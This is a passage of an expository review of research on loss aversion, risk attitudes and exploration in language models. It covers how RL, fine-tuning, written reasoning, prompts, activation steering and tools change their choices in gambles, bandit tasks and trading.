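Developers often train models towards a chosen utility function without RL. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer works out the desired choices in advance and the model learns to copy them. In a related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely.

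### Why rewarding profit should remove loss aversion

Suppose a coin flip loses $100 on tails and wins G on heads. In the simple version of prospect theory, an agent with a λ of 2 accepts only if G is above $200, so it refuses flips with G between $100 and $200 even though they are profitable on average. Refusing a flip with G = $150 gives up an expected (150 − 100)/2 = $25, which is also the average cost of a refusal across that range.

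Suppose the agent accepts a flip with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a number that the model computes from the prompt. Its expected reward is p × (G − 100)/2, and each step of RL changes z in proportion to the slope of that reward:

change in z ∝ p(1 − p) × (G − 100)/2

The change is positive when G is above $100 and negative when G is below $100. With enough training, the agent's cut-off should fall from $200 to $100, giving a λ of 1. A gain-seeking agent's λ should rise to 1 for the same reason.

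The speed of this change depends partly on the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a flip the agent accepts half the time but only about 0.01 for one it accepts 1% of the time. The agent's choices therefore change first on flips near the old cut-off of $200. A very cautious model may learn nothing from this kind of training, because an agent that refuses every flip earns zero each time and gets no data on what accepting would have paid.

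### When rewarding profit fails

The argument depends on the reward being equal to the payoff. Suppose instead that a human rater scores a win by the amount won but a loss by twice the amount lost. The average score for a flip is then (G − 200)/2, which is positive only when G is above $200, so training preserves a λ of exactly 2. Rewarding the agent only for how often it wins can instead teach it to give losses too little weight. If each winning bet earns one point and each losing bet earns zero, the agent learns to take a bet that wins $10 nine times in ten and otherwise loses $200, although the bet loses $11 on average.

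Rare losses cause a different problem. A bet that wins $1 with a 99% chance and otherwise loses $200 loses about $1 on average, but 61% of 50-round games contain no loss at all. Over thousands of games, the losses appear and the average reward is accurate. But if a developer caps rewards and losses at $10 to keep training stable, the bet seems to earn 89 cents on average and the agent learns to accept it.

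Training on short episodes discourages exploration. Suppose a familiar option pays $10 every round, and an untried one has a 10% chance of paying $20 every round and otherwise always pays nothing. An agent that tries the new option once, and stays only if it pays, earns an average of 11T − 9 dollars over T rounds, compared with 10T if it never tries. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if there are more than nine rounds. Training in five-round episodes would teach the agent to avoid the untried option, and it might keep avoiding it in a 300-round game.

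Even when training works as intended, a λ of 1 doesn't guarantee good betting. If an agent has a 60% chance of doubling its stake and a 40% chance of losing it, and is rewarded for its average final wealth, it maximizes its expected reward by staking everything every round. After ten rounds, its average wealth is 6.2 times what it started with, but it has a 99.4% chance of being broke. Rewarding the logarithm of wealth instead leads to the Kelly stake, which here is 20% of the agent's wealth each round.

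### Reasoning models and conversational models

For training on problems with checkable answers, the most detailed evidence comes from Ge and colleagues. Their three pairs of gambles, each with an all-loss mirror version, were:

- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4.

The prompt either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past outcomes of each option. Ge and colleagues also swapped the order of the options and varied whether the model had to explain its choice. These variations produced 324 questions, and each model was asked every question ten times. For comparison, 360 people in the United States chose between the same gambles.

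The seven leading models in the study split into two groups. The choices of three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser who follows expected value. The correlations were below 0.5 for the four conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). The split remained when the prompt was reworded.

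The conversational models did not simply repeat human errors. None of the seven models' choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with expected value, which Ge and colleagues attribute to having picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it. Conversational models often changed their answer when the two options swapped places, while reasoning models almost never did.

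Reasoning models were also insensitive to whether the sums were gains or losses. This is limited evidence about loss aversion, because a model counts as consistent if it reverses its choice when gains become losses. Someone who follows expected value does this, preferring an 80% chance of winning 5,000 to a sure 3,500, but a sure loss of 3,500 to an 80% chance of losing 5,000. The typical chooser in prospect theory also reverses, taking the sure gain and the risky loss, and so gets the same perfect score. Any λ is compatible with that score, since λ multiplies the value of both options when both are losses and doesn't affect the choice between them. This may also explain why people were much less sensitive to gains and losses than the conversational models were, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues.

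All seven models moved away from expected value when they saw past outcomes instead of odds. Ge and colleagues call this the description–history gap. It was modest for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. People moved slightly toward expected value. Arithmetic is a more likely cause than prompt length, since many models did better with 100 outcomes than with 20. A model has to count or add up the outcomes to compare two histories, and one that replies with a single letter has no room to write down the sum. The gap matters for agents because they usually see results rather than odds.

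The results with histories are also a reason to distrust the study's proxy for loss aversion, the ratio of a model's consistency (μ) among losses to its consistency among gains. With stated odds, GPT-4.1 had a μ of 205 among gains and 0.01 among losses. With histories, it had a μ of 0.01 among gains and 39 among losses. Taken literally, GPT-4.1 went from ignoring losses to being 3,900 times as sensitive to them as to gains. The estimates are also very imprecise. With stated odds, the 95% interval for GPT-4.1's μ among losses runs from 0.01 to 42.

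### Is mathematical training the cause?

Commercial models differ in too many ways to show which part of their training matters. Ge and colleagues therefore compared open models that come in both a conversational and a reasoning version. The table gives the fitted μ for gains and then for losses. The fitting procedure capped μ at 1,000.

| Model | Stated odds | Histories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 57 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 2.45 |
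| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 / 403 | 7 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 56 / 0.01 | 17 / 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 726 / 1,000 | 668 / 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 |
| Olmo-3-7B Think | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |

In all three pairs, the reasoning version was far more consistent when the prompt stated the odds, and Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference. The benefit didn't always extend to cases where the model had to work out the odds from past outcomes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used stated odds almost perfectly but was not much better than a conversational model in those cases.

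Versions of the Olmo 3 models are available from each stage of their later training, so the effects of the stages can be compared. The stages are, in order, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and RL on problems with checkable answers. With stated odds, the 7B Think model already had values of 1,000 and 509 after the supervised stage, so RL had little left to improve. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of DPO or RL and suggest that the supervised stage is the main source of the difference.

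The evidence for that explanation is weaker with histories. The same model's values were 22 and 11 after supervised fine-tuning, 1,000 and 824 after DPO, and 1,000 and 466 after RL. DPO therefore seems to have helped this model learn from past outcomes, although the larger Olmo model changed much less. Neither model's improvement came from the RL stage. RL could still have had an indirect effect if the worked examples in the supervised stage came from another model that had been through RL.

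According to Ge and colleagues, the Instruct model's supervised training began from the Think model's supervised version, so it had already had the same training in reasoning. With stated odds, its values then fell from 1,000 and 509 to 309 and 130. Training for conversation may have weakened its ability to calculate, or only made it less likely to calculate before answering.

The study had no mixed gambles, so these results don't measure λ. On the Iowa card decks, the reasoning models had the highest λs. Training in mathematics seems to make choices more consistent and closer to expected value, but it is not yet known whether it also lowers λ in models that start out loss averse.

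### Base and instruction-tuned versions

A base model has only been through the first stage of training, on general text. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared two base models with later versions from the same families. They first gave each model a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance, using a neutral, bold or cautious prompt. A higher score means more willingness to take risks. They then had the models choose between two lotteries at a time and looked for the formula that best predicted the choices.

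| Model | Neutral | Bold | Cautious | Lottery choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |

With a neutral prompt, every model scored in the survey's "average" band, and instruction tuning lowered the score by only 2 to 4 points. Tuning had a much larger effect on how much a prompt could change the score. The gap between scores with bold and cautious prompts grew from 10 to 27 points for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. An instruction-tuned model mostly adopts the attitude the prompt describes, so its neutral score is a poor predictor of how it will behave in a prompted role, such as a cautious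 retirement adviser.

Instruction-tuned models were also the most predictable in the lotteries. Wang and colleagues tried a wide range of formulas, and prospect theory was not the best fit for any of the six models. The other two later versions are Qwen2.5-Math, which specialises in mathematics, and a Llama model that learned to imitate the written answers of DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues describe both as "RLHF-aligned", meaning trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, but neither is a good example of such training, so the comparison provides little evidence about its effects.

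Their low predictability also seems to conflict with the result for reasoning models in the description–history study. One reason may be that, as Wang and colleagues mention, reasoning models sometimes got stuck and never gave a final answer. Another may be that some lottery pairs had equal expected values. If half of the pairs were ties and a model that maximizes expected value chose at random in those, even a perfect formula could predict only about 75% of its choices. The 74% for Qwen2.5-Math could therefore come from a model that chooses erratically or from one that maximizes expected value almost perfectly.

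There is little direct evidence on how training on human ratings affects loss aversion. The fall in λ from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 doesn't isolate that effect, because the models differ in many other ways. A convincing test would measure λ with mixed gambles immediately before and after training on ratings, and include a survey of which bets the raters themselves would accept.

### What RL teaches a bandit player

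A developer can train a model on a bandit task by rewarding it directly for its payoffs. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, first tested the open models Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B without such training. With ten arms and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried only four arms on average, and the larger two tried about six and a half. The models settled early on the best arm they had found and stopped exploring.

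Not knowing a better method was only part of the problem, because the 27B model often failed to follow one it was given. It was told to write out the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm and then follow it, and it identified the right arm in 87% of its written calculations. When the calculation was right, it chose that arm only 21% of the time and the best of the arms it had already tried 58% of the time.

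The 2B model had a cruder habit of repeating whichever arm appeared most often in its history, even if that arm gave low rewards. A trader with this habit would seem unwilling to give up a losing position, although the losses would not be the cause. A similar habit could explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 tended not to switch planets in the reversal game.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models with RL on their own written reasoning and the payoffs that followed, which lowered regret for both. When the most common arm in the history had appeared up to ten extra times, the 2B model repeated it in 35% of choices, down from 70% before training. The rate remained high when the arm had appeared many times. The share of arms that the 2B model tried fell at first but had risen by 12% by the end of training. Adding an extra point of reward each time the model chose an untried arm worked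 better, raising the share from 50% to 70% and lowering regret further. This fits the argument about short episodes, since payoffs alone gave the model too little reason to explore over 50 rounds.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, looked more closely at how trained players achieve lower regret. They trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 50-round games with five arms and tested them on 64 games of 300 rounds. The first version was rewarded with its actual payoffs. The second was rewarded with a score based on the true average of the arm it chose, which removes luck from the reward. The third earned a point whenever it chose the same arm as UCB. The fourth learned by supervised fine-tuning from worked UCB calculations. The table also includes a "greedy" program that always chooses the arm with the best average so far.

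| Player | Average payoff | Chose the best arm | Chose the best-looking arm | Games without the best arm after round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no bandit training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0 of 64 |
| RL on payoffs | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 1 of 64 |
| RL on true averages | 1.01 | 81% | 96% | 2 of 64 |
| RL to match UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 5 of 64 |
| Supervised on UCB | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 4 of 64 |
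| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 2 of 64 |
| Greedy program | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 16 of 64 |

All four kinds of training raised the average payoff and made the model choose the best-looking arm far more often. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains come largely from better exploitation and warn that trained agents are more likely to abandon the best arm early and never return to it.

That warning rests on few games. Chance alone would produce a difference of five games out of 64 versus none about 6% of the time. The version that learned from payoffs abandoned the best arm in only one game, fewer than UCB did. The untrained model never abandoned the best arm, but this was because it kept returning to every arm, including the bad ones, rather than because of skill, and it earned less as a result.

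The written reasoning of the version trained to match UCB gives stronger evidence of a flaw. For an arm with n trials by round t, the standard algorithm adds a bonus of 0.5 × √(ln t / n) to the arm's average payoff. The model had settled on a different formula:

bonus = 0.5 × √(ln(n + 1) / n)

For an arm with two trials, the standard bonus rises from 0.70 in round 50 to 0.84 in round 300, so the algorithm eventually tries the arm again. The model's bonus stays at 0.37 until it picks the arm again, so two unlucky results can make the model abandon a good arm permanently. The formula gives losses no extra weight, and two disappointing gains would have the same effect, so this is not loss aversion, though an observer might call it that.

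One supervised model learned only from games that paid 1 or 0, so its training included no losses. In games with negative payoffs, it made systematic errors in simple sums and then often ignored its own calculations, and its worst results were poor. The RL version, which learned to match UCB in the same training games, remained reliable when payoffs were negative. An agent trained only on gains may therefore mishandle losses simply because it can't do the arithmetic.

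RL pushed exploration in opposite directions in the two studies, apparently because the models started with opposite faults. Gemma 2B had settled on a few arms too early and learned to try more, while Qwen2.5-7B had spread its choices too widely and became greedier. Both changes moved the models towards choices that earned more reward over 50 rounds. Model size also mattered. Chen and colleagues found that a 3B version of Qwen barely improved when it was trained only on its score on the true averages, but did improve with UCB as a teacher.

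### Training a model to a chosen attitude to risk

Developers can also decide in advance how cautious a model should be. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, described portfolios by their expected return m and standard deviation s, both in per cent, and scored them with the formula

V = m − b × (s² + m²)

where b is the model's aversion to risk. Twelve models, each of which had to answer with a single letter, all turned out to be risk averse, with values of b between 0.003 and 0.011. For a sense of scale, take one portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 10% and 30%. They score equally when b is 0.0057. Llama 3.1 8B, with a b of 0.009, prefers the safer one.

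Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two target values of b, 0.0001 and 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, the formula gives the odds with which the model should choose one over the other, and training adjusted the model until its own odds came close to these. This is supervised fine-tuning, since the model learns to copy target odds rather than earning rewards. On pairs it had not seen, the fitted values of b were 0.000087 and 0.00456. At 0.00456, the model should prefer the riskier portfolio in the example.

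Training brought the estimates close to both targets, though not quite as close as Buchanan and Foster say. They report that both targets lie within the estimates' 95% intervals, but the intervals calculated from their standard errors, 0.000081 to 0.000093 and 0.00453 to 0.00459, narrowly exclude them. The errors of 13% and 1.3% are still too small to change many choices. Training also nearly eliminated the model's bias towards one of two identical portfolios. But in the version with the higher target, adding a third portfolio clearly worse than the other two shifted the choice between them more than it had before training.

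The formula describes risk aversion, not loss aversion, because it has no reference point and its standard deviation counts outcomes above the average as well as those below it. Wang and colleagues came closer to training models to be loss averse. One of the six targets in their fine-tuning experiments was prospect theory with a λ of 2.25 and a reference point of 500, so that a payoff of 400 counts as a loss. After DPO, their models agreed with the target's choices in 85% to 93% of new lotteries, close to the 95% limit set by randomness in the target's own choices. Supervised fine-tuning achieved 77% to 87%. Adding up to 40 sample choices to the prompt, without training, brought no improvement.

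Developers can therefore train a model towards loss aversion as well as away from it. But high agreement doesn't prove that the models learned a λ of 2.25, because a formula that gives losses no extra weight might match most of the same choices. Fitting λ to the trained models' choices in mixed gambles would show whether they did. When Wang and colleagues trained models towards other levels of risk aversion and gave them a questionnaire about everyday risks, the answers about money changed much more than those about health, ethics, leisure and social life.

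Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, studied a form of risk aversion that does not concern money. They trained models with an adjustable setting, α, that lets users choose how cautious the model is without retraining it. The reward is the average score of the worst fraction α of a model's answers, so α = 0.2 counts only the worst fifth and α = 1 counts all of them. The scores measured harmfulness, toxicity and the positivity of film reviews. On harmfulness at α = 0.2, a setting not used in training, the model scored 8.54, almost the same as a separate model trained for that setting (8.58). An untrained model given the setting in its prompt scored 0.98.

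Liu and colleagues did not test any gambles, so whether such a model would also refuse bets is unknown. If developers applied the same rule to money, it would produce strict risk aversion. At α = 0.5, the agent would refuse the flip that wins $110 or loses $100, because only the worse half counts, which is the loss of $100. Adding $100 to every outcome changes the choice to a sure $100 or a flip for $210 or nothing. The agent would still refuse the flip, because its worse half is now $0, whereas a loss-averse agent would accept it.

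### The disposition effect before and after RL

No published study appears to have measured the disposition effect in the same model before and after RL. The bandit results are a poor substitute because a bandit player owns nothing and has no purchase price. How RL would change the disposition effect depends on the market the agent trains in.

The asset of unknown quality described earlier has a 45% chance of rising after three falls and a 55% chance after three rises. If each move is $1, keeping the loser loses 10 cents per period on average, and keeping the winner earns 10 cents. Training that rewards profit should therefore teach an agent to sell losers and keep winners. But the training signal is weak, because each result is a gain or loss of $1 while the averages differ by only 20 cents. Detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 390 results of each kind.

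In a market where prices tend to revert, the same reward should instead teach the agent to sell winners and hold losers, a disposition effect that is profitable there. Researchers could train one copy of a model in each market, then test both with identical price histories but different purchase prices. This would show whether RL changes the influence of the purchase price or only the agent's forecasts.

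If past prices don't predict future ones, as in the simulated market Garcia used, rewarding profit creates no incentive for the agent to change whether it sells winners or losers. The agent might learn to trade less to save on fees, but any disposition effect it had before training could remain unchanged.

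## What written reasoning, tools and instructions do to them

People who use a commercial language model usually can't retrain it, but they can have it reason in writing before it decides, add an instruction to its prompt, or connect it to a calculator. These changes leave the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, the same, so any change in its choices comes from what happened when it decided. Ge and colleagues compared reasoning models with conversational ones, but those models also differed in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning during the decision.

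### Reasoning before a bet

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered small open models coin flips that win G dollars or lose L dollars. Both amounts ranged from $5 to $14, which gives 100 combinations. Two of the models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, can answer with written reasoning switched on or off. The researchers fitted the chance of accepting a flip with the formula

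P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁G + b₂L)))

A model is equally likely to accept or refuse when b₀ + b₁G + b₂L is zero, which happens at

G = −b₀/b₁ + λL, where λ = −b₂/b₁

The researchers call −b₀/b₁ an "entry fee", the extra gain that any flip must offer before the model accepts it.

With reasoning on, both Qwen3 models had a λ of about 1. This estimate is fairly precise because the amounts are close together. A model with no entry fee that accepts all 45 flips with G above L and refuses all 45 with G below L must have a λ between 0.93 and 1.08.

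Several models that answered directly gave unstable results. In some fits, larger losses made acceptance more likely, which Tak and colleagues interpret as a failure to understand the task. Reasoning made the choices orderly enough to measure λ, and the measured λ was neutral. This doesn't show that reasoning reduces loss aversion, because the direct answers often gave no meaningful λ for comparison.

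Even with reasoning, Qwen3-4B would on average sell items such as mugs and notebooks for as little as $5.17 but pay up to $7.89 to buy them. An agent that traded at those prices would lose $2.72 each time it bought an item and sold it again. Loss aversion predicts the opposite, since an owner who counts giving up a mug as a loss should demand more for it than a buyer would pay. The researchers suggest that models trained to be helpful may quote a fair price instead of bargaining for themselves.

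Buchanan and Foster also had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing between two portfolios. The models' choices generally became less random, but their risk aversion did not move in a consistent direction. Their tendency to favour a portfolio because of its position in the prompt grew in three models and reversed in the fourth. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63. If those figures are log-odds, then when the portfolios are equally good, the model would choose the one in the favoured position 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% with it.

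Reasoning also had no clear benefit in decisions with less arithmetic. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, October 2026) tested seven models on 30 management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias. The score was how far the answer shifted between the two versions, as a share of the answer scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 answered both with and without thinking. GPT-5.1's average shift was 0.24 without thinking and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither model thought for long. GPT-5.1 averaged about 120 tokens (word fragments) of thinking, and Claude averaged 440 to 620.

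The loss-aversion scores are hard to interpret. All seven models shifted away from the human pattern, by 0.59 on average, but the study had only five loss-aversion scenarios, and the size of the shift varied between them. Kraishan counts a shift in either direction as bias because he considers the detail that differs between the two versions irrelevant. But he notes that someone who follows expected value would shift the same way in these scenarios. If so, a large negative score may reflect good decisions, and there is no reason to expect more thinking to reduce it.

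Comparisons of this kind also need to stop the model from reasoning in its direct answers. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did not do this. Even when the prompt asked for no working, 29 open models answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate model tested gained 2.7 points from written reasoning when the baseline prompt only requested a direct answer, and 16.0 points when the baseline forced one. Kraishan's count of zero thinking tokens doesn't rule out this problem, since a model can still reason in its visible answer. Studies that find little effect of reasoning may therefore be underestimating it.

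### Fear in the prompt and in the activations

Tak and colleagues tried to make models fearful in two ways. One was a prompt that told the model to pretend to be a person who feels unsafe, expects the worst and wants to hide. The other added a direction to the model's activations, as in the slot machine study. The researchers found this direction, v, by comparing texts labelled as fearful or neutral, and added it to the activations h in two of the model's layers:

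new h = h + c × v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, so c sets the strength of the change. In the main tests on Qwen3-4B, c was 35.

| Condition, Qwen3-4B with reasoning | A sure gain or a chance of a larger one | Coin flips that can lose money |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion | Follows expected value closely | λ of about 1 |
| Fear prompt | Almost never gambles | Refuses every flip |
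| Fear added to activations | Gambles less, but still responds to expected value | Demands an entry fee |

The fear prompt made λ impossible to estimate, because the model refused even the flip that wins $14 or loses $5. If loss aversion alone caused that refusal, and the model valued money in proportion to the amount, its λ would be above 14/5, or 2.8. The researchers draw the boundary 5% higher, at 2.94, only to have a line to plot.

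A test that uses only small sums can't distinguish an entry fee from loss aversion. Suppose an agent weighs gains and losses equally (λ = 1) but accepts a flip only if the gain exceeds the loss by at least $2.50. On the ladder that Yechiam and Tarabeih used, where the gain is always $6, it accepts a possible loss of $3 and refuses one of $4, so its estimated λ is 1.75. If the gain were $60, it would accept a loss of up to $57, and its estimated λ would be about 1.04.

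Fear also reduced gambling when the model had nothing to lose, so it seems to have made the model more cautious about gambles in general. That caution can explain the refused coin flips without an increase in λ.

The models' written reasoning suggests that the two methods work differently. With the fear prompt, Qwen3-8B's reasoning described how a frightened person would behave ("If I'm scared, maybe I'm more risk-averse"), and its answer followed from that. This resembles role-play, as with the loss-averse persona in the portfolio experiments. When the researchers changed the model's activations instead, its reasoning about the same question repeated itself and began to discuss which option was worse, although the task was to choose one. Part of the measured effect may therefore be confusion. Adding a random direction of the same size to the activations would help to separate the effects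 of confusion from those of fear.

These gambles don't test whether fear would make a model sell its losing shares. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) says its own measurements of models can't capture panic selling.

### Telling a model to be rational

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested whether instructions can correct biases. They first gave 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 sixteen classic psychology questions and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. Ten questions concern beliefs, such as how likely an event is, and six concern preferences, such as which gamble to take. The table shows how often the most advanced large model in each of four families gave the typical human answer to the preference questions, where that answer is irrational under expected utility theory. That theory is the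 standard economic account of rational choice, in which people judge their total wealth instead of separate gains and losses.

| Preference question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Cautious about gains, risk seeking about losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Misweighting probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging combined gambles separately | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
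| Avoiding unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| More impatient about the present than the future | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The same models did better on questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. Llama's errors included overconfidence, looking for evidence that confirms a belief, and letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. GPT-4 ignored sample size in one question.

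Newer models gave rational answers 41 percentage points more often than older ones on belief questions, but 23 points less often on preference questions. Larger models gave rational answers 24 points more often than smaller models of the same generation on belief questions, but 33 points less often on preference questions. Bini and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test: training on human ratings teaches models human preferences, and more data and computing power help them answer probability questions correctly.

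The trend in preferences is weak evidence about loss aversion because only one of the six questions measured it. The trend also stops in 2024, and most of the models in the June 2026 gambling tests had a λ close to 1.

Beliefs about future prices can also affect selling decisions. In a forecasting task based on price-like charts, the smaller models expected high or low values to persist for longer than they did. The larger models were nearly right one step ahead but made the same mistake five steps ahead. An agent with this bias would expect a high price to stay high and so would be slow to sell a winner, which would weaken a disposition effect.

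The researchers then added different instructions to the prompts. They tested the two longer instructions only on the first three preference questions in the table, which come from prospect theory.

| Added to the prompt | Compared with | Change in rational answers |
|---|---|---|
| Think as a rational investor who uses expected utility | No addition | +4 points on preferences, +3 on beliefs |
| Think as a real-world retail investor | No addition | −4 points on preferences, no clear change on beliefs |
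| Rational investor, plus a four-step expected utility procedure | Rational investor alone | −10 points, possibly chance |
| Rational investor, plus a summary of prospect theory and a warning to avoid its mistakes | Rational investor alone | −29 points |

The prospect theory summary raised human-like answers by 20 points, even though the prompt told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. Yechiam and Tarabeih had found that models copy loss aversion from research papers, but their prompt told the models to use only the information provided, so this result is better evidence of copying. It still rests on only three questions and on older models.

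The answer format may explain why the four-step procedure failed. The template put the choice first, followed by a confidence rating and an explanation of fewer than 50 words. A language model writes its answer in order, so a calculation in the explanation comes too late to affect the choice. If the researchers kept this template for the four-step prompt, a model without hidden reasoning could not write out the steps before choosing. The procedure also requires the model to include its existing wealth, which the questions don't specify.

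The template also asked the model to label its reasoning as intuitive or analytical. The rational-investor instruction raised the share of analytical labels by 11.4 percentage points, and answers with that label were rational 40 points more often. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 points, about the whole benefit of the instruction. But the label also came after the choice, so it may only have been generated to fit the answer already given.

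The instruction that reduced bankruptcies at the slot machine specified the best action, whereas a model told only to be rational has to work out what that means.

### What a calculator can't correct

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) lists tool use among the ways researchers hope to make models more rational. Different tools have very different effects. A calculator works out expected values from the numbers an agent gives it. A belief tracker records results and estimates how likely each outcome is. An execution rule places the trade when a stated condition holds, so the agent doesn't make the final decision.

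A correct calculation can leave a biased choice unchanged. Suppose a share trades at $50 and is equally likely to rise by $10 or fall by $11. The calculator gives an expected price of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 39 = $49.50, so keeping the share loses 50 cents on average. Two agents receive this answer, one that paid $60 for the share and one that paid $40. Both use the value function of Tversky and Kahneman's median subject, with a curvature of 0.88, a λ of 2.25 and, for simplicity, no probability weighting.

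| | Paid $60 | Paid $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected price if the agent keeps the share | $49.50 | $49.50 |
| Subjective value of selling now | −17.1 | 7.6 |
| Subjective value of keeping | −16.4 | 5.9 |
| Choice | Keep | Sell |

The agent that paid $60 can accept the calculator's answer and still keep the share. It compares a certain loss of $10 with an equal chance of losing $21 or breaking even, and the curvature of its value function makes it prefer the gamble. The agent uses the purchase price only after the calculation, to turn each price into a gain or a loss.

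A belief tracker corrects the agent's forecast before it reaches the calculator. If the agent wrongly thinks that a share that has fallen is due for a recovery and puts the chance of a rise at 60%, the calculator does the sum correctly and returns $51.60. A tracker that counts past rises and falls could bring the forecast back to 50%, but the agent might still keep the share for the reason in the table.

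An execution rule that sells whenever the expected price is below the current one ignores the purchase price, so it would sell both shares. But a rule that sells once a share is 15% below its purchase price would sell only the share that cost $60. The agent would then sell a loser and keep a winner, the reverse of the disposition effect, although the two shares have identical prospects.

An execution rule also helps when agents don't act on their own calculations, as happened with Gemma 2 27B in the bandit task and Kimi K2.5 in football betting.

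Belief trackers may be especially useful to agents that learn from results. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found a strong recency bias in models' repeated choices, although their overall choice rates resembled people's. Suppose an option wins eight times and then loses twice. A simple count gives it an 80% chance of winning. An agent that gives each result twice the weight of the one before would estimate 25%, and would probably abandon the option. This could look like loss aversion, but the same agent would overrate an option that lost eight times and then won twice. If the odds can change, it makes sense to give recent results some extra weight, and the developer has to choose how much.

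In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) gave trading agents measures calculated by a program, such as price trends and volatility. They also had several models check one another's information and added a memory of past decisions. In backtests on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares, the full system balanced return and risk better than ordinary trading agents did. Adding a risk-manager stage to a simpler system brought no consistent benefit. The researchers measured returns and drawdowns (falls from a peak), so their results don't show whether any of these additions changed how readily the agents sold winners and losers.

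### Lending an agent an exploration algorithm

Bandit tasks provide direct evidence on what an external procedure adds. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) used posterior sampling, a standard algorithm that explores by acting on random but plausible guesses. When each arm pays either 1 or 0, the algorithm represents its beliefs about an arm's chance of paying out as a Beta(1 + wins, 1 + losses) distribution. In each round it draws one possible chance for every arm from these distributions, chooses the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's win or loss count.

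Suppose one arm has won three times and lost once, and another is untried. The average estimate of the chance of paying out is 4/6, or 67%, for the first arm and 50% for the second. A greedy agent would choose the first arm. Posterior sampling tries the second with a probability of 1 − 4/6, or 33%, because its true chance of paying out could be anywhere between 0 and 1. As results accumulate, the estimates become more certain and the algorithm explores less.

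Arumugam and Griffiths had three language models carry out the steps. One kept a written summary of the beliefs, another generated a plausible guess from the summary, and the third chose the best action under that guess. This procedure produced exploration even though none of the prompts told a model to explore.

Their first test had five arms, one that gave a reward 60% of the time and four that did so 40% of the time. Over 100 rounds, the version run by GPT-4o had lower regret than the ordinary algorithm when its sampling temperature, which sets how random its output is, was 1.2. At a temperature of 1 or below, its guesses often favoured the arm with the most wins so far, so it behaved more like a greedy player. The result at 1.2 comes from 20 runs, and exploring less can be better in a short game. Arumugam and Griffiths expect the greedy versions to keep accumulating regret in longer games.

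The procedure did worse when the model had more to keep track of. In a game called RiverSwim, an agent can drift downstream for a reward of 0.005 or swim upstream for a reward of 1, but each upstream stroke succeeds 35% of the time. On a river with three positions, GPT-4o couldn't maintain the beliefs well enough to succeed, while the reasoning model o1-mini matched the ordinary algorithm. On a longer river, planning errors returned. A competing agent that wrote reflections on its failures gave up on swimming upstream and settled for 0.005. It may have done this because it didn't explore systematically, although the behavior looks like an aversion to failure.

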